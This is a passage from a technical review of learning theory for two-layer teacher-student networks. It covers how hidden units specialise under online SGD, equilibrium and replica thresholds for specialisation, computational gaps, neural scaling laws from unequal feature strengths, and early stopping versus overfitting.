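These conditions do not identify the teacher units. They also hold if each student vector is a mixture of many teacher vectors, as long as the mixing is a rotation or reflection among the units that preserves their sum. For example, with three units, let the first student vector be $-\frac13w^*_1+\frac23w^*_2+\frac23w^*_3$, and define the other two in the same way, with the coefficient $-\frac13$ on $w^*_2$ and $w^*_3$ respectively. On an input for which the teacher's weighted sums are 1, 0 and 0, the student's are $-\frac13$, $\frac23$ and $\frac23$. Both sets add up to 1, and so do their squares. The difference first appears in the sum of cubes, which is 1 for the teacher and about 0.56 for the student.

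Single overlaps therefore remain small after the student has learned the quadratic part. Their typical size rises from $\sqrt{1/d}$ to $\sqrt{1/K+1/d}$, which for $K=d=400$ is an increase from 0.05 to 0.07. For ReLU units, the loss on this plateau is

$$2\Big(\frac12-\frac1{2\pi}-\frac14-\frac1{4\pi}\Big)=0.0225,$$

about 3 percent of its initial value. Half of this comes from the higher degrees of the teacher's output. The other half comes from the higher degrees of the student's own output, which at this stage have nothing to do with the teacher's.

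A kernel method learns the same quadratic approximation from on the order of $d^2$ examples, so the student has so far gained nothing from being able to move its features. If the activation function has no components beyond the quadratic, training ends here. Zhou and colleagues simulated such a network, and its loss fell to zero as the closed equations predicted, without the units needing to specialise.

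Odd activation functions such as erf and tanh have no quadratic part, so networks that use them skip this stage. For erf units, the loss falls from 0.667 to 0.030 as the student learns the linear part, and the plateau begins immediately afterwards.

### How long a single overlap takes to grow

On the plateau the linear and quadratic errors are zero, so only higher-degree errors can drive the units. The *specialisation exponent* $r$ is the lowest degree above two at which the activation function has a nonzero Hermite coefficient. It is 3 for tanh, erf and ELU (which is $z$ for positive $z$ and $e^z-1$ for negative $z$), and 4 for ReLU. Unlike the information exponent, $r$ leaves out the linear and quadratic parts, because the student has already learned them.

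Let $\omega$ be the largest overlap of one student unit with any teacher unit. Without noise, it grows roughly as

$$\frac{d\omega}{dn}=\frac{2r\eta\varepsilon^2}{Kd}\,\omega^{r-1},\qquad \varepsilon^2=\frac{\mu_r^2}{r!}.$$

The factor $1/K$ is there because the student unit and the teacher unit each enter their network's output with weight $1/\sqrt K$. Integrating from a starting value $\omega_0$ up to a fixed size gives

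$$n\approx\frac{Kd}{2r(r-2)\,\eta\,\varepsilon^2}\,\omega_0^{-(r-2)} .$$

Each student unit has $K$ teacher units to choose from, and the largest of $K$ Gaussian overlaps exceeds their typical size by a factor of about $\sqrt{2\log K}$. This makes $\omega_0$ proportional to $\sqrt{\log K/K}$. Since $d$ is proportional to $K$, the number of examples at fixed $\eta$ is

$$n\propto\frac{K^2}{\eta\varepsilon^2}\Big(\frac{K}{\log K}\Big)^{r/2-1},$$

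or $K^{1+r/2}$ up to logarithms.

This is much slower than the escape from the symmetric saddle in a narrow network, which takes on the order of $d\log d$ examples. In a narrow network, the units' sizeable average overlap with the teacher units makes small differences grow exponentially. In the proportional limit, the average overlap is only about $1/K$, or 0.0025 for 400 units, well below the random spread of 0.07. The exponential effect is then negligible, and each overlap has to grow from its own small value.

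The growth law is only partly derived. The force on $\omega$ also contains sums over all the other units, and at the start of the plateau these sums can be as large as the term $\omega^{r-1}$. Zhou and colleagues assume that the sums do not cancel this term on average, so that the time-averaged growth stays within constant factors of the formula. They checked this assumption numerically, but the constants in the predicted times remain uncertain. The formula also treats $\omega_0$ as small, although it is about 0.2 for $K=d=400$.

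To test the scaling, they trained networks with $K=d$ up to 560 at $\eta=0.1$. The activation functions were polynomials with a linear part, a quadratic part and one further term of degree 3, 4, 5 or 6. They defined the onset of specialisation as the first time the average overlap under the best one-to-one matching of student and teacher units exceeded its plateau value by 0.1. For even $r$ they used squared overlaps, because the overlaps can be positive or negative. The measured times followed the prediction closely for all four exponents.

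### Noise and the largest useful learning rate

A larger $\eta$ shortens the plateau, but the noise of single steps limits how far one can raise it. As with a single student unit, the rescaling after each noisy step shrinks every overlap slightly, which adds a second term to the average change:

$$\Delta\omega=\frac{2\eta\varepsilon^2\omega}{Kd}\Big(r\,\omega^{r-2}-\eta\,a\,\mathcal L_r\Big),\qquad a=\mathbb E\big[g'(z)^2\big],$$

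where $\mathcal L_r=T_r-2R_r+Q_r$ is about 2 on the plateau. The two terms balance at $\omega_0$ when $\eta=r\omega_0^{r-2}/(\mathcal L_ra)$. Training at a fixed fraction of this learning rate needs $K^r/(\log K)^{r-2}$ examples, up to constants.

| Activation function | $r$ | Fixed $\eta$ | Noise-limited $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, erf, ELU | 3 | $K^{5/2}/(\log K)^{1/2}$ | $K^3/\log K$ |
| ReLU | 4 | $K^3/\log K$ | $K^4/(\log K)^2$ |

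A single student unit learning from a single teacher unit with information exponent $r$ needs only about $d^{\,r-1}$ examples. The last column has an additional factor of $K$ because a student unit must find one teacher unit among many when the labels give only the sum of their outputs.

For ReLU units, a fixed kernel needs of order $d^4$ examples to learn the degree-four part of the target, so $K^4$ examples may be no improvement for that part. But the kernel needs of order $d^6$ examples for the degree-six part, and so on, whereas a student unit that has found its teacher unit reproduces all the higher degrees at once.

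### Quadratic shielding

The noise estimate is too pessimistic because of what Zhou and colleagues call *quadratic shielding*. On the plateau, the student's error contains only parts of degree $r$ and above, and its size is proportional to $\varepsilon$. A step multiplies this error by $g'$, which comes mostly from the linear and quadratic parts of the activation function. Single steps therefore have size $\varepsilon$, while the average force on an overlap is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$.

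Most of this random motion disturbs the linear and quadratic parts of the student's output. Gradient descent corrects these disturbances within about $d^2/\eta$ examples, long before the units specialise. The only motion that can accumulate is the rotation among units that the quadratic stage did not determine, because it leaves both parts unchanged. Along these directions, the contributions of the linear and quadratic parts to the gradient cancel exactly for each example, leaving steps of size $\varepsilon^2$.

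The variance of the accumulated noise thus falls from order $\varepsilon^2$ to order $\varepsilon^4$, and the learning rate can be about $a/\varepsilon^2$ times larger. For a ReLU, $a=\frac12$ and $\varepsilon^2=\frac1{48\pi}=0.0066$, which gives a factor of 75. (The derivation keeps only the degrees up to four, which gives $a=0.44$ and a factor of 66.) Specialisation speeds up by this factor only if the learning rate rises by the same factor. At a fixed learning rate, shielding only keeps the noise from slowing the growth. The power of $K$ is the same in either case.

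The derivation assumes that the weights move only along the free directions, but ordinary SGD also moves them slightly off these directions at every step. Zhou and colleagues tested this approximation with 16 students that had the same teacher and plateau weights but received different inputs. With $K=d=100$, the repair time was about 25,000 steps. Over shorter periods, the variance between the students' overlaps grew at a rate proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, and over longer periods, to $\varepsilon^4$. This is good evidence that the filtering is real, although the test covered only $r=3$ and $r=4$ at one network size.

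Shielding may also explain why the simulated networks specialised on the noise-free schedule at $\eta=0.1$. For the test activation with $r=4$, the unshielded formula gives a learning-rate limit of about 0.18 for $K=d=100$ and about 0.04 for $K=d=560$, so without shielding, noise should have delayed the widest of these networks. Shielding makes the limit about 300 times higher. The limit still falls as the network widens, so no fixed learning rate can work for every width, but this would matter only far beyond the sizes tested.

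### Three patterns of specialisation

The growth law also shows which sign an overlap takes. For $r=3$, the force is proportional to $\omega^2$ and always positive, so a negative overlap shrinks in size and a positive one grows. For $r=4$, it is proportional to $\omega^3$ and has the same sign as $\omega$. A ReLU unit that happens to point slightly away from a teacher unit therefore turns further away until it points in the opposite direction. The simulations showed three patterns:

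| Activation function | Hermite degrees above 2 | What the units do |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, GELU, softplus | even only | some align with a teacher unit, others point in the opposite direction |
| tanh, erf | odd only | all align in the end, but some student units point in opposite directions for a while |
| ELU | both | all align, without such pairs |

In tanh students, the temporary pairs of opposite units lower the loss. Half of the loss on the plateau comes from the student's own higher-degree output, and because tanh is odd, two opposite units cancel each other and remove their share of it. The pairs dissolve once each unit has a teacher unit to match. Early in specialisation, several student units can also turn towards the same teacher unit before the matching becomes one-to-one.

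After each student unit has settled on a teacher unit, the matched overlaps obey a simple equation. If they all have the same value $\omega$, it is

$$\frac{d\omega}{dn}=\frac{2\eta}{Kd}\sum_{\ell\ge2}\frac{\mu_{\ell+1}^2}{\ell!}\,\omega^{\ell}\,(1-\omega^2).$$

This refinement takes on the order of $Kd/\eta$ examples, far fewer than the plateau takes. With tanh or ELU units, the matched overlaps end at 1. With ReLU units, the more general equation for unequal overlaps has a stationary point at every combination of overlaps of $1$ and $-1$, so reversed units, the anti-aligned units that trap narrow ReLU students, can stay reversed. The share of units that end up reversed depends on the initialisation and the earlier stages, so this equation does not determine it.

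Zhou and colleagues describe such students as stuck in suboptimal configurations, but in a wide network the resulting loss is small. If all matched overlaps are 1 or −1, the terms of every even degree above two drop out of the loss to leading order. Small corrections spread over all the units can restore the linear and quadratic parts. The remaining loss is of order $1/K$, compared with a plateau loss of 0.0225 that does not depend on $K$. A reversed unit still lies along the same line as its teacher unit, so reversal matters more for exact recovery of the teacher than for test error.

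No closed set of equations yet describes specialisation. For ELU units, Zhou and colleagues can describe a whole training run with five numbers when the student starts as a noisy copy of the teacher. This start skips the specialisation transition because each student unit already overlaps clearly with its own teacher unit. The theory also does not cover students wider than their teachers or networks in which the second layer learns.

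### Teacher units of unequal strength

In the settings so far, all teacher units contribute equally to the label, so nothing makes the student learn one long before another. When their contributions differ in size, the loss can fall in many separate steps. This possibility interests theorists because theories of feature learning usually predict plateaus and sudden drops, while the loss of large language models falls smoothly as a power of the amount of data and the size of the model (a *neural scaling law*).

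Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, showed how the two fit together. Their teacher has $M$ perpendicular units with output weights $a_1\ge a_2\ge\dots\ge a_M$ and an even activation function with an information exponent above 2. Both layers of the student learn, but each output weight always equals the squared length of its unit's first-layer vector.

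Suppose the activation function is the normalised fourth Hermite polynomial. Before a student unit has found teacher unit $m$, the square of their overlap $R$ (scaled here to lie between −1 and 1) obeys

$$\frac{d(R^2)}{dt}\approx8a_m R^4,\qquad\text{so}\qquad R^2=\frac{1}{1/R_0^2-8a_mt}.$$

The student's overlap with teacher unit $m$, which has strength $a_m$, stays near its initial value $R_0$ for most of the time until about $t=1/(8a_mR_0^2)$, when it rises sharply. A teacher unit with half the strength therefore takes twice as long to learn. Learning unit $m$ reduces the loss by an amount proportional to $a_m^2$.

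Now let the strengths fall as a power law, $a_m\propto m^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>\frac12$. The student learns unit $m$ at a time proportional to $m^\beta$, and the loss that remains is

$$L\propto\sum_{q>m}q^{-2\beta}\approx\frac{m^{1-2\beta}}{2\beta-1}\propto t^{-(2\beta-1)/\beta}.$$

For $\beta=1$, if the first unit takes time 1 to learn, the student has learned ten units by time 10 and a hundred by time 100. The loss is then 5.8 and 0.6 percent of its initial value, respectively. The steps in the loss become invisible because, after $m$ units have been learned, the next removes only about $1/m$ of the remaining loss, or 1 percent after the first hundred.

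This calculation assumes that the teacher units do not interfere with one another. Ren and colleagues mainly had to prove that online SGD comes close enough to this ideal. With very small initial weights, the student units hardly affect one another before they align with teacher units. Once a student unit matches a teacher unit, that teacher unit no longer contributes to the error or attracts other student units. The order in which the network learns the teacher units depends on each one's strength and its largest initial overlap with any student unit.

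A student with $K$ units can learn roughly the $K$ strongest teacher units, up to logarithmic factors, so its loss levels off at a value proportional to $K^{1-2\beta}$. The loss falls more slowly with the number of examples $n$ than with training time, because weaker teacher units need a smaller learning rate as well as more time. With the best learning rate for each $n$, the loss falls as $n^{-(2\beta-1)/(2\beta)}$. For $\beta=0.8$, the exponent is $-0.375$ in the number of examples, compared with $-0.75$ in training time at a fixed learning rate.

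Ren and colleagues simulated gradient descent on the population loss with 2048 inputs, 1024 teacher units and $\beta=0.8$. They compared students of different widths by compute, defined as width times training time. The lowest loss for a given amount of compute should scale as compute to the power $-\frac13$, but the simulated loss fell slightly faster. They attribute the difference to the finite number of teacher units. Their theorem covers only teachers whose width is at most a small power of $d$, so it does not apply to the widths in this simulation.

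Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, proved the same law in training time for quadratic units, whose information exponent is 2. Their teacher's width grows as $d^c$, for any $c$ below 1. The student again learns teacher direction $m$ at a time proportional to $1/a_m$. If all strengths are equal, the loss falls in a single sharp step, which turns into a smooth curve as $\beta$ increases. When $\beta>\frac12$, a few strong directions account for most of the target, and a fixed number of student units can reach a small loss with about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. When $\beta<\frac12$, the student has to learn a fixed fraction of all the directions, so its width must grow with the teacher's.

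Because rotations among quadratic units do not change the output, Ben Arous and colleagues count a teacher direction as learned when it lies in the span of the student's vectors. Their online algorithm then finds the missing rotation in a final step by fitting to new examples.

Both results assume that feature strengths follow a power law and derive a power law for the loss. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026), another paper on sudden learning, makes the general point that if a network learns single features in sharp steps, the steps can add up to any decreasing curve. It obtains power laws only after assuming them for the data. The theory therefore explains how sudden specialisation can be compatible with smooth loss curves, but not why real tasks should have features with power-law strengths. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling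 laws in extensive-width networks*, point to natural images and word frequencies, which follow power laws, but they note that neither directly measures the importance of features.

For online SGD, the case of unequal strengths at a width proportional to $d$ is still open. The proofs of Ren and colleagues and Ben Arous and colleagues cover only narrower teachers, and Zhou and colleagues treat only equal strengths. Equilibrium calculations, which determine what an ideal learner could learn from a given amount of data, suggest what to expect. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, equal output weights lead to one collective transition, while unequal weights lead to a sequence of transitions.

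## Specialisation when training examples are limited

A fixed training set of $n$ examples may not contain enough information to favour a specialised student over one whose units all carry the average feature. Online SGD doesn't have this problem because it never runs out of examples, so its plateaus only affect how long a student needs to train. To find out whether $n$ examples are enough, physicists can consider all students that fit them about equally well and work out what most of those students look like, without following training. Even when the examples are sufficient, gradient descent may not find a specialised student, and for some networks it appears to need far more examples than an ideal learner would.

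### Averaging over students instead of following one

Let $E$ be half the sum of squared errors over the training set. The *equilibrium method* assigns each setting of the weights a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta E}$, where $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. At $\beta=0$ the examples have no influence, and as $\beta$ grows, only students with the lowest training error remain probable. Gradient descent with added random noise would visit the weights with these probabilities if it ran long enough. Bayes's rule also gives these probabilities for labels with Gaussian noise of variance $1/\beta$.

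In 1998, Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, applied this method to erf students with as many units as their teacher. The teacher vectors are perpendicular, the student vectors have the fixed length $\sqrt d$, and both networks divide their output by $\sqrt K$. They took the limit of high temperature and very many examples, in which the training error equals the population loss $L$. Let $R$ now be each student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit and $S$ its overlap with each of the others. The most probable overlaps minimise the *free energy*

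$$F=\alpha K L-s,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\beta n}{Kd},$$

where $e^{ds}$ is the volume of weight settings that have these overlaps. The first term favours students that fit. The second favours unspecialised students, because far more weight vectors are unrelated to any single teacher unit than close to one.

For wide networks (with $K$ still much smaller than $d$), everything depends on the difference $\Delta=R-S$. In terms of the Hermite coefficients of the activation function, the free energy becomes

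$$\frac FK=\alpha\sum_{\ell\ge2}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}\,(1-\Delta^\ell)-\tfrac12\log(1-\Delta^2).$$

The sum starts at degree 2 because the student has already learned the linear part through the average feature. The logarithmic term, which penalises specialisation, is about $\Delta^2/2$ for small $\Delta$.

### Continuous and abrupt transitions

A ReLU has a quadratic part, with $\mu_2^2/2=1/(4\pi)$, so a small specialisation $\Delta$ lowers the first term by $\alpha\Delta^2/(4\pi)$ and raises the second by $\Delta^2/2$. The decrease is larger than the increase when $\alpha>2\pi$. Specialisation therefore begins with a *continuous* transition at $\alpha=2\pi$, above which the best $\Delta$ grows from zero in proportion to $\sqrt{\alpha-2\pi}$.

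The erf function has no quadratic part, and its cubic part gains only $\alpha\Delta^3/(24\pi)$. For any number of examples, this is less than $\Delta^2/2$ when $\Delta$ is small enough. A slightly specialised erf student is therefore never better than an unspecialised one, but a strongly specialised one can be. The transition is *abrupt*. At $\alpha=69.1$ the best $\Delta$ jumps from 0 to about 0.75, and the loss falls from 0.0150 to about 0.009.

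Networks with two erf units are an exception because their transition is continuous. Exchanging the two student units turns $\Delta$ into $-\Delta$ without changing the free energy, which rules out a cubic term. With three or more units, no exchange has this effect. Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, repeated the calculation for erf units and extended it to ReLU units, for which they found a continuous transition at every width. The table gives the thresholds in $\alpha$ from both studies.

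| Units | $K$ | A specialised state appears | It becomes the most probable | The unspecialised state becomes unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| erf | 2 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| erf | 5 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| erf | large | 61.0 | 69.1 | $4\pi K$ |
| ReLU | 2 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| ReLU | 10 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| ReLU | large | 6.28 | 6.28 | 6.28 |

Oostwal and colleagues warn against comparing the erf numbers with the ReLU numbers, because rescaling an activation function also rescales $\alpha$. The important difference is in the last two columns. At a continuous transition, the unspecialised state stops being stable as soon as specialisation becomes favourable, so a learner that starts in that state can improve gradually with each further example.

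At an abrupt transition, specialised students are already more probable given the data, but the unspecialised state is still stable. To leave that state, a learner has to pass through students that are less probable than those on either side. The formula for wide erf networks gives a barrier of about 0.028 in $F/K$ at $\alpha=69.1$. With 10 units and 1,000 inputs, a student at the top of the barrier is roughly $e^{-280}$ times as probable as an unspecialised one, so random noise will practically never carry a student across. A learner can therefore have enough data to specialise while its test error remains that of an unspecialised student.

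More data eventually removes the barrier. For wide erf students this happens at $\alpha=4\pi K$, or $n=4\pi K^2d/\beta$ examples. The extra factor of $K$ arises because the instability, like the growth rate in online learning, depends on the average overlap with the teacher units, which is only $1/K$. Training can still fail beyond this point. Biehl and colleagues reported only that the unspecialised state disappears, but Oostwal and colleagues found that another poor state replaces it and persists for any number of examples. In this state each student unit overlaps less with one teacher unit than with each of the others.

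ReLU students also have a second state, with $R$ negative, whose loss is nearly as low in a wide network. The Hermite expansion of a ReLU has only even degrees above degree 1, so a wide network has the same free energy and the same loss at $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$. In the second state each unit is anti-aligned, as almost all units are in the minima where Arjevani and Field found a loss of about 0.18. Their networks sum the outputs of the units without scaling. Dividing the output by $\sqrt K$ divides the loss by $K$, which makes 0.18 negligible in a wide network.

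To check the theory away from its limits, Oostwal and colleagues simulated students with 50 inputs and four units at $\beta=1$, a much lower temperature. They trained the students by making random weight changes and accepting or rejecting them according to the training error. Each student started with a slight bias towards one of the two states. The two states had similar errors for ReLU units and very different errors for erf units, as predicted. Because the starts were biased, these runs show that the states exist but not how often training from random weights would end in each.

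### Thresholds at low temperature

The high-temperature limit is convenient but unrealistic, since practical training aims for a low training error. At lower temperatures the training error and the population loss differ, and the calculation requires averaging the logarithm of a sum over all students. Physicists do this with the *replica method*. They calculate the average for several identical copies of the student and then let the number of copies go to zero. There is no general proof that this last step is valid, although the method has a good record.

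Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, did the calculation for wide erf networks and found that the transition is abrupt at every temperature. In the limit of zero temperature and with noiseless labels, it occurs when the number of examples equals the number of weights ($n=Kd$), and the loss drops straight to zero. But the unspecialised state remains locally stable however large $n/(Kd)$ is.

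The corresponding result for ReLU units came only in March 2026. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, found a continuous transition at

$$\frac{n}{Kd}=\frac{2\pi}{\beta}+\frac{\pi-2}{2}=2\pi\Big(\frac1\beta+0.091\Big).$$

The threshold is 6.9 examples per weight at $\beta=1$ and 1.8 at $\beta=5$, and it tends to 0.57 at zero temperature, so specialisation can start with little more than half as many examples as weights. The number 0.091 is the variance of the nonlinear part of a ReLU unit's output. Before specialisation, the nonlinear part is unrelated to the teacher and acts like additional noise, so the threshold stays above zero even at zero temperature.

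Far above the threshold, the activation function no longer matters, and the loss falls as $Kd/(2\beta n)$ for both ReLU and erf. Afanah and Rosenow assume that all hidden units behave alike and that all copies of the student are equivalent. They did not test whether the solution is stable when the copies are allowed to differ, so the exact value of 0.57 is less certain than the continuous onset.

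### What carries over to gradient descent

Ordinary gradient descent does not sample weights with probability $e^{-\beta E}$, but Ahr and colleagues argued that the equilibrium theory can still partly apply to it. If the probability that an algorithm produces given weights depends only on their training error, then students with the same training error are equally likely, as they are in equilibrium sampling. Their typical overlaps and test error are therefore the same under both methods. However, the algorithm may reach a given training error much more or less often than equilibrium sampling does, and the number of examples at which specialisation takes over depends on how often each training error is reached.

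The argument was tested with SGD on a fixed training set of 7,500 examples, using students with 150 inputs and 10 erf hidden units. Training went through plateaus, as in online learning. For learning rates up to about 2, the training and test errors on these plateaus lay close to the theoretical curve, in either the specialised or the unspecialised state. At larger learning rates, the test error was higher than predicted and the hidden units were much more strongly correlated. Large steps evidently make SGD more likely to reach some students than others with the same training error.

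Equilibrium theory can therefore predict what a plateau looks like when the learning rate is small, but not when training will leave it. Biehl and colleagues describe the equilibrium transitions as counterparts of the online plateaus, because permutation symmetry causes both. The correspondence is limited, though. In online learning, two-unit and three-unit erf students both have a plateau with an unstable symmetric saddle, and their loss curves don't show that one transition is continuous and the other abrupt.

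### Enough data, but no fast algorithm

When the transition is abrupt, some tasks may be learnable in principle but not in reasonable time. Aubin, Maillard and colleagues made this precise in *The committee machine* (2018) for a network whose hidden units each output +1 or −1 and whose label is their majority vote. They compared two learners, both given the distribution from which the teacher's weights were drawn. The ideal learner averages over all teachers compatible with the data. The other, *approximate message passing* (AMP), is a fast algorithm that repeatedly updates an estimate of each weight and of its uncertainty. Researchers widely believe that no other fast algorithm does better on problems of this kind.

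With two hidden units and Gaussian weights, the transition is continuous at about 2.04 examples per input dimension, and AMP matches the ideal learner. With many units it is abrupt:

| Examples $n/(Kd)$ | Ideal learner | AMP |
|---|---|---|
| below 7.65 | unspecialised, error approaches 0.28 | the same |
| above 7.65 | specialised, error jumps down and then falls as $1.25\,Kd/n$ | stays at 0.28 |

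Random guessing would give an error of 0.5. A specialised solution exists from 7.17 onwards, but at first it is not the best. AMP stays on its plateau until $n$ is of order $K^2d$, so the *computational gap* between the two learners is a factor proportional to $K$. A gap can also occur with only two units if the teacher's weights are restricted to $+1$ and $-1$. The ideal learner then identifies the teacher perfectly from 1.54 examples per input dimension, while AMP needs 1.99.

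The formulas for the ideal learner are proved under one technical assumption, and the behaviour of AMP in large systems is known exactly. It is only conjectured that every fast algorithm fails in the gap, but other calculations support this by giving the same power of $K$. Wide erf students lose their unspecialised state at $n$ of order $K^2d$. For online SGD, inserting the largest stable learning rate into the escape formula for small rates gives a requirement of order $K^2d\log d$ examples.

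### Fixed training sets for networks as wide as their input

When $K$ grows in proportion to $d$, the number of weights in a network is of order $d^2$, and so is the number of examples in a training set of comparable size. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) analysed ideal learning in this setting for two-layer networks, and *Statistical physics of deep learning* extended the theory to more layers.

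Below a critical value of $n/d^2$, the ideal student learns the best quadratic approximation to the teacher but does not match any individual teacher unit. The paper calls this the *universal phase* because the student's error does not depend on whether the teacher's first-layer weights are Gaussian, binary or something else. This phase corresponds to the plateau that online SGD reaches after learning the quadratic part. Above the critical value, the student's units begin to align with teacher units, starting with those that have the largest output weights. The student's advantage over methods with fixed features is greatest in this phase. In simulations with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, a network of fixed random features with about three times as many parameters did clearly worse than the ideal student. In networks with several hidden layers, the layers closest to the input need the fewest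 examples to specialise.

Finding the specialised solution can again be hard. *Statistical physics of deep learning* reports tests with two random samplers, a method that combines spectral estimates with message passing, and the Adam optimiser. When the teacher's output weights took only a few discrete values, these algorithms stayed in unspecialised states, whose errors the theory also predicts. The estimated time to specialise grew exponentially with $d$ for many teachers.

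Equal output weights are the simplest discrete case, and Zhou and colleagues' online students did specialise with them. The two findings are compatible because online ReLU students train on of order $d^3$ different examples, up to a logarithm, compared with $d^2$ here. Fresh examples may therefore let students eventually leave an unspecialised state in which they would otherwise stay stuck. Nobody has yet worked out how many examples, between $d^2$ and $d^3$, gradient descent needs if it can reuse them.

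### Features first, overfitting later

Equilibrium theory describes the end of training, but practitioners often stop earlier. When labels are noisy, the stopping time matters because a student with more weights than examples can eventually fit the noise. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) follows gradient flow on a fixed training set until the student fits the noise. The student's output is an average over $K$ units, as in the mean-field limit, and gradient flow trains both layers. Each label is a function of the input's component along one direction, plus noise of standard deviation $\tau$. The ratio $n/(Kd)$ stays fixed as the network widens, so a wider network gets more examples.

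The size of the output weights limits how well such a student can fit noise. By a theorem of Peter Bartlett from 1996, its capacity to correlate with random labels is at most a constant times $\bar a\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\bar a$ is the average absolute output weight. To fit the noise exactly, this capacity has to be at least $\tau$. Hence $\bar a$ has to reach a size of order $\tau\sqrt{n/d}$, which is proportional to $\sqrt K$. If the output weights start at order one, gradient flow needs a time of order $K$ to make them that large, whereas it learns the target direction in a time of order one. The starting size of the output weights therefore decides what the student learns:

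| Time | Output weights start at order 1 | Output weights start at order $\sqrt K$ |
|---|---|---|
| order $1/K$ | almost no change | learns the best linear approximation |
| order 1 | learns the target direction; training and test error fall together | fits noise; training error falls, test error stays constant |
| order $K$ | fits noise; test error rises | fits the remaining noise, if any; test error rises |

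In the last stage of the left-hand column, the first-layer vectors also turn away from the target direction, until their overlap with it falls to order $1/\sqrt K$. Montanari and Urbani call this *feature unlearning*. The test error ends at the level of a fixed-feature method, even though the student had learned the right feature much earlier.

Early stopping works well for students with small initial output weights. Training can stop at any time well above 1 and well below $K$, and this window becomes about ten times longer when the network is ten times wider at the same $n/(Kd)$. A student with large initial output weights has no such window, because it never learns the feature. Greater width does not by itself make overfitting start earlier.

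These time-scales come from a calculation that replaces each example's error, as a function of the weights, with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. Ordinary SGD on real two-layer networks with 200 inputs and 32 to 512 units followed the calculated curves closely. The rigorous result is much weaker, because it guarantees a small difference between training and test error only for times well below $K^{1/4}$. For a network with 10,000 units, $K^{1/4}$ is 10, while the calculation predicts a time of order 10,000.

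The analysis also covers only one target direction in detail, so it does not cover how units separate to learn different teacher units. With several directions, the relevant times can grow as $\log d$. If $K$ is much larger than $\log d$, the units should still have time to separate before overfitting begins, but Montanari and Urbani left this case to future work.

### An equilibrium model that misses the specialists

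Equilibrium calculations usually assume that all hidden units are statistically alike. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) show what this assumption can miss in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*. They trained ReLU networks with 512 hidden units by gradient descent with weight decay and added noise, a procedure that samples from an equilibrium distribution. The label was the product of four of the 35 inputs, each of which was $+1$ or $-1$. A network that cannot single out these four inputs needs very many training examples.

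Their simplest theory is "mean-field" in a different sense from the infinite-width limit. It replaces the influence of all other units on a given unit with an average. The units are then independent draws from one distribution, which must reproduce that average. The theory predicts roughly how many examples the network needs to begin learning the target. Beyond that point, the real network improves much faster than the theory predicts.

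Only 9 of the trained network's 512 units became strongly correlated with the target, and in these units the weights on the four relevant inputs were much larger than those on the other inputs. The units compete to remove the same remaining error, as two units with unequal initial output weights do. Here, units that happen to be better aligned have the advantage, and weight decay keeps the others small. A theory that draws all units from the same distribution, with no direct interaction between them, therefore spreads the learning too evenly.

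Göring and colleagues corrected the theory without restoring the interactions. They replaced the original weight decay, which penalises the weights on all inputs equally, with a penalty on input $j$ of approximately $1/\langle w_j^2\rangle$, where the angle brackets denote the average over units. If the weights on an input grow, their penalty falls and they can grow further. The revised theory closely matched the test errors of trained networks over a range of training-set sizes and noise levels. Göring and colleagues also proved that, once a small difference between relevant and irrelevant inputs exists, the noise variance at which learning becomes possible no longer shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$.

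The repair reproduces the effect of the competition without modelling the competition itself, because the units in the theory remain independent. It also requires the target to depend on a few individual inputs. If the teacher's vectors point in random directions, no input is more relevant than another, so penalising each input separately would not single out a useful subset.
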